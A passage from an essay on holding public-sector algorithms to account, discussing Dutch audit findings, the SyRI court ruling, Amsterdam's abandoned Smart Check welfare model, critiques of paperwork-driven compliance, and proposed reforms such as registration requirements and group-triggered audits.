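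These findings reached Parliament, which can question the minister and demand changes. Its committee on digital affairs sent the auditors written questions about iTrechter, and the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026) contains the replies, including the figure of about half the profiles. The auditors can only report and recommend, so iTrechter did not have to stop while the privacy assessment was missing.

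Outside audits are also limited to a small sample of algorithms, and whoever chooses the sample largely determines which faults are found. The Dutch register lists 694 high-risk or impactful algorithms. Testing all of them at nine a year, the number tested in the 2022 report, would take about 77 years.

### The SyRI judgment

A court can stop a system, which an auditor cannot do. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a fraud-detection system that linked government files. The claimants included civil liberties groups and a trade union federation, so no individual had to prove that SyRI had flagged them.

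The court assessed the SyRI legislation mainly against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows the state to interfere with private life only if this is necessary and proportionate. The judges accepted that fighting welfare fraud is a legitimate aim. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour, and the law did not require it to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The court therefore could not check whether the system was proportionate or avoided discrimination, and people could not defend themselves against a result they did not know about. The court held that the legislation breached Article 8 and had no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

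The court ruled against the state because SyRI's safeguards were too weak for anyone to check whether the system discriminated. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The ruling puts the burden on the authority to make its system open to checking before using it on citizens. But going to court is slow, and the judgment came more than five years after the rules on SyRI took effect.

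### Smart Check: a careful pilot that failed

After SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal, Amsterdam tried to build a risk model that would avoid their faults. The model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications that needed further investigation. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* (2025) jointly reconstructed the project, with access to the model and the city's test results.

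The city followed most of the advice experts give. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and left out nationality, gender and age. It consulted outside specialists and the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. When it tested for bias, it found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers gave some past cases in the training data more weight than others until the difference had largely disappeared.

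In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications for about three months, hoping for fewer and fairer investigations. Bias reappeared, but now the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The alderman responsible ended the project late that year.

Bias testing before the launch was useful but not sufficient, because the correction worked on old files and the people who applied in 2023 were different. When consulted, members of the Participation Council objected to the project on principle. They did not want the city to treat applicants as suspects, but the city went ahead with the pilot. Disclosure let journalists examine the model, but only after the city had dropped it.

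A limited trial that compared the model with caseworkers protected applicants, and so did a politician's willingness to abandon the model after the city had spent several hundred thousand euros. Britain's HMRC also ran a pilot before it stopped thousands of families' Child Benefit, but it then launched a different procedure from the one it had piloted, on a larger scale. An authority could rely less on a politician's willingness to stop by announcing beforehand which results would end the trial. Amsterdam could have promised to stop if Smart Check was no more accurate than caseworkers, or if it wrongly flagged any large group much more often than others.

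### Do these instruments reward paperwork?

Critics argue that authorities can satisfy such requirements by producing documents, whether or not anything improves for citizens. Das and colleagues warn of "a performative compliance exercise". The cases above show how this can happen. In Canada, authorities can earn points that lower a system's level by describing an appeal process. Dutch customs counted its inspections but not what they uncovered.

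Gaikwad and colleagues also warn of what they call "legitimacy before protection". People may come to trust a government's use of AI because it publishes inventories and plans, before they have any binding way to challenge a decision. Their main example is North Carolina, where a state framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but explicitly creates no enforceable right, so residents cannot use it to make an agency comply. The researchers present the effect on trust as a risk to be tested. Their evidence came from 49 policy documents and interviews with nine members of a state advisory council, and could not show whether residents had been misled.

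These documents are still useful. Because the law required a written privacy assessment, the auditors could establish that the police had skipped it. SyRI failed in court largely because the state had disclosed too little. The better response to the criticism is to attach consequences to the documents, and reformers have proposed several such consequences.

One option is to make publication a legal duty, which the Dutch government has so far declined to do. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the state secretary told parliament that a duty was not yet appropriate. He preferred to develop standards that independent IT auditors could check, with each authority answering to its elected council for the auditor's findings. He also asked the government's internal audit service to test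 whether the register is complete and accurate. That test matters more than the register's legal status, because a duty to publish is hard to enforce if nobody looks for missing systems. An auditor could find some of them by comparing the register with software contracts and with the letters that agencies send to citizens.

Sanctions would give authorities a reason to comply before an auditor arrives. Because taxpayers would pay any fine on a public body, a legislature could instead bar authorities from using a system to refuse, reduce or stop a payment unless it is registered and has a published assessment. In Finland, publishing a deployment decision is already a formal step before automation begins. Under this rule, if Elena discovered that the city had never registered its risk score, the tribunal could order the city to release her payment without deciding whether the model was any good.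 The rule should not affect approvals, so that other tenants don't lose money because of the city's omission.

Outside bodies also need access to the systems themselves. An auditor who reads only the register entry for a risk model can't discover that it is set up wrongly, as one of the customs profiles was. The usual objection is security, which the Court of Audit partly accepted when it examined the customs profiles but published no details of how they work. For criteria that smugglers could exploit, a reasonable compromise is to give auditors confidential access and publish their conclusions.

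The last proposal is to let affected groups trigger an inquiry. At present, auditors and ombudsmen mostly choose their own subjects, and an organisation that wants a binding ruling has to go to court, as the SyRI claimants did. A legislature could let a tenants' association that has collected, say, 50 similar refusals require the auditor, within eight weeks, to open an inquiry or explain in writing why not. Well-organised groups would use this right more than others, and some requests would be weak, though the auditor could turn those down quickly. The auditor could also use the good requests to decide which of the 694 important algorithms on the register to test first, since it has time to test only a few each year.
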